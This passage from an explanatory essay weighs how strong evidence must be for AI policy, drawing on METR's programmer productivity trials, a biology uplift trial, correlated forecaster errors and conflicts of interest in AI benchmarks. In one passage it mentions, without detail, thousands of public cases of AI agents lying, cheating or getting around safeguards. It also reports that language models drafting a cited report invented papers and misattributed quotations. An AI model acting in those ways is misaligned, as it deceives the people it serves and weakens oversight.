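new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one person gives a claim a 1% chance and another gives it 50%. A rumour with a ratio of 3 moves them to about 3% and 75%, and they still disagree. An experiment with a ratio of 10,000 moves them to about 99% and 99.99%.

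Waiting for the experiment can mean ignoring stronger evidence. Ten independent rumours, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of about 59,000, so together they are stronger evidence than the experiment. A court would have excluded all ten. But if ten people heard the same story from the same neighbour, their reports count as one rumour, and the court would have excluded only one rumour's worth of evidence.

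Cotra also values scientific rules as a protection against bias, because anyone can check whether a researcher registered a hypothesis in advance but not whether he is honest. For this reason she sympathises with Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on probabilities of extinction, although she strongly disagrees with them about the risk. She thinks that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, they would be much more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful rules for AI.

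Cotra fears that AI will advance faster than the scientific process, and that scientific caution therefore has "a serious chance of getting us killed", but she doesn't want to abandon that process. Ten or fifteen years ago, people argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised. Those questions are now settled, and researchers can study thousands of public cases in which agents lied, cheated or got around safeguards. Cotra doesn't expect evidence as solid as the link between tobacco and lung cancer, but she thinks scientists could still agree on enough, in time, to justify serious technical standards, partly because fast progress in AI gives them so much to study.

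The example of Arrhenius is weak evidence of how much science loses by its caution, because people remember him for having been right. A fair estimate would also count the speculative arguments of 1896 that turned out to be wrong. The comparison with courts is incomplete too. Courts acquit a defendant when the evidence is too weak, but there is no agreement on what should happen to AI in the same situation.

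### Can trials keep up?

Cotra's main example is a trial run by her own organisation, METR. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI for each one.

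The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five. They warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of work or for later models, and one of the programmers thought that citing it even three months later would be a mistake.

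METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the new data were unreliable. More programmers had refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30–50% admitted holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

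Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours without AI. AI shortens eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so her total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If she keeps the last two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 10%.

In METR's raw figures, the returning programmers saved 18% of their time, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and the new ones saved 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger.

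Cotra blames the breakdown on programmers' dread of working without AI. METR agrees that this was the main cause, but adds that cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably drove some people away too. It is considering shorter trials, possibly with better pay, and trials in which researchers set the tasks, which would prevent programmers from holding any back but make the work less realistic. The failure therefore shows that one study design stopped working, which is a smaller problem than AI becoming impossible to study.

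In the other trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

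Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three central tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These nine successes were too few to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The 95% interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Registering the measure in advance made a difference here. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the gap was 80% to 63%, which was significant. A team free to choose its main result afterwards could have announced that AI makes beginners better at laboratory work. Hong and colleagues reported the null result first. They also pooled all five tasks in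 a further analysis, which they clearly labelled as post hoc. It suggested that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Modest help is therefore plausible, but the trial gives no sign of the large boost one might expect from models that beat experts on biology tests, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any AI model.

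Both trials corrected beliefs that people had formed from benchmarks, intuition or their own experience, which supports the critics who want controlled studies. The trials also support Cotra. METR published its first result within weeks of finishing, and Hong and colleagues needed six months, which is quick for science. Even so, anyone who applied the 19% slowdown to programmers in early 2026 would probably have been wrong, and a trial of mid-2025 models can't show what a beginner could do with later models.

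### When twenty estimates count as two

Readers often rely on agreement between forecasts when they lack a decisive test. Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and argue that this consistency across "independent methods strengthens the signal". They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

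Statisticians can calculate how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same one. The average of their estimates is then only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. For 20 forecasters with a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or 1.9.

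| Correlation between errors | What 20 estimates are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Asking more people hardly helps when their errors are correlated, because averaging removes the errors peculiar to each person but leaves the errors they share. If the correlation were 0.5, the average forecast of all 2,778 researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey would be about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasts.

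Nobody knows how strongly forecasters' errors about AGI are correlated, because none of the forecasts has resolved. The 2022 tournament suggests that the correlation is high, since superforecasters and experts both underestimated all four of the AI results that the organisers highlighted. But forecasters can also agree because they have all seen the same good evidence, like five witnesses to one car crash. The formula applies to the errors they share, and we can't tell from their agreement alone how large those errors are.

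Sarma and colleagues also rate how robust the common signals are, meaning how consistent and independent each one is. They give a high rating to trends in computing power, to investment and to the shift towards earlier dates, and a medium one to the steady improvement of models as developers add computing power and data. Specific dates and economic forecasts get a low rating. Because the ratings don't measure accuracy, the high rating for the shift towards earlier dates doesn't mean that those dates are probably right. That rating seems generous even as a measure of independence, given their own warning about shared networks.

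The same question applies to the language models that drafted their text (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5). The researchers who checked the drafts found misattributed quotations, papers that did not exist and claims worded more confidently than in the sources. They saw no sign that the errors leaned in one direction, but watched for blind spots that all the models might share. The companies that built the models also have a stake in what governments believe about AGI. At least one error remains in the published text, which wrongly says that full automation of labour, as the AI Impacts survey defined it, requires deployment.

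### Deference

People defer when they adopt a view because others they trust hold it, without checking the reasons. This is often sensible, since someone with no time to study AI will do better to copy a good forecaster than to guess. But if they then publish the forecaster's number as their own, readers will count one person's judgement twice.

One critic within effective altruism thinks members trust their community to reject any argument with an obvious flaw, so they assume that anyone who points one out must be mistaken. If everyone assumes someone else has checked an argument, perhaps nobody has. For example, the bug in the AI 2027 model went undisclosed for eight months even though the code was public.

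Still, members of these communities disagree with one another, and much of the criticism described here appeared on their own forums. Forecasters could reduce the double counting by publishing two numbers, one from their own reasoning and one that takes other people's opinions into account. Someone who averages forecasts could then use only the first number.

### Who makes the measurements

Even a careful, independent forecaster may depend on data from people with an interest in the result. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test models. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results, and they might have refused to contribute had they known earlier. Access doesn't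 prove that OpenAI trained the model on the problems, but outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it hadn't.

In another case, Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking where users vote for the better answer. The version it released was substantially different. Sarma and colleagues also cite research in which outside testers often got much lower scores than the developers reported.

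The most important measurement for near-term forecasts is how much AI speeds up AI research, and AI companies hold almost all the data on it. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", but gave no figure that anyone could check. Surveys of the companies' staff are not much better evidence. Programmers in a METR study thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, and AI companies' staff have more reason than those programmers to believe that AI helps. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic also rests on unpublished company data.

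METR is independent of the companies, but it supplies a large share of the evidence everyone else uses. It measures time horizons, ran both trials of programmers and assessed Anthropic's progress. One of the laboratory trial's two senior authors works there, as does Cotra. A blind spot at METR would therefore affect evidence that appears to come from several sources. In its favour, METR reported a slowdown that almost nobody had predicted, and then told readers not to trust its own follow-up.

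### Acting before the evidence is in

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 by Yoshua Bengio and an international group of experts to inform governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for stronger evidence may be too late. The group's own schedule illustrates the problem, because they had planned a report every year, but AI advanced so quickly that they issued two updates that autumn, before the second edition came out in February 2026.

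The phrase "evidence-based AI policy" is disputed. Its supporters argue that drastic measures need strong evidence, and that extinction is an extraordinary claim. Amodei, who takes the risks seriously, thinks some of the most vocal people in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. The critic who compared AI 2027 with a railway budget objects that people who speak of "impending risk" assume what the evidence hasn't shown. He would rather governments prepare for crises in general. Finland, where he lives, plans to keep essential services running through any emergency, and he would include AI in such plans because they cost little and help in many situations.

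Opponents of a high standard of proof answer that doing nothing is also a policy, and has no better evidence behind it. Such a standard can also favour whoever profits from delay, as it did when tobacco companies spent decades asking for more proof that smoking causes cancer. Some policies would produce the missing evidence, such as requiring outside auditors to examine the largest models.

Part of the dispute is about how heavily to discount an uncertain estimate. Suppose the true benefits of projects of some kind vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, and an estimate of one project's benefit has a typical error of σ. The best guess is then

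estimate × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If σ equals τ, this halves the estimate. If σ is ten times τ, it divides the estimate by 101. In that second case, an AI safety project that looked 50 times as good as a health programme with well-established benefits would be worth about half as much as the programme after the discount, while one that looked 500 times as good would be worth about five times as much. So a large discount may be necessary, as supporters of strong evidence argue, but their opponents are right that an uncertain project can still be the better choice. Neither side can calculate the discount for AI, because nobody knows how much such projects really differ in value.

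Courts offer a more practical answer than Cotra's essay does. They require less evidence for a search warrant than for a conviction, because a search does less harm to an innocent person. A government could likewise require less evidence to mandate audits or reports of dangerous incidents than to impose a ban. This also partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify restrictions to the people they restrict, since a smaller burden needs less justification.

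Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which observations would make them change course. Their examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Much like preregistering a trial, this would keep either side from changing the standard after seeing the result. It would work badly if AI became dangerous within a few months of meeting a trigger, and Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest timelines there may be little time to react. Also, only the companies can supply the figure for how much AI research is automated, so a government would first have to make them report it.
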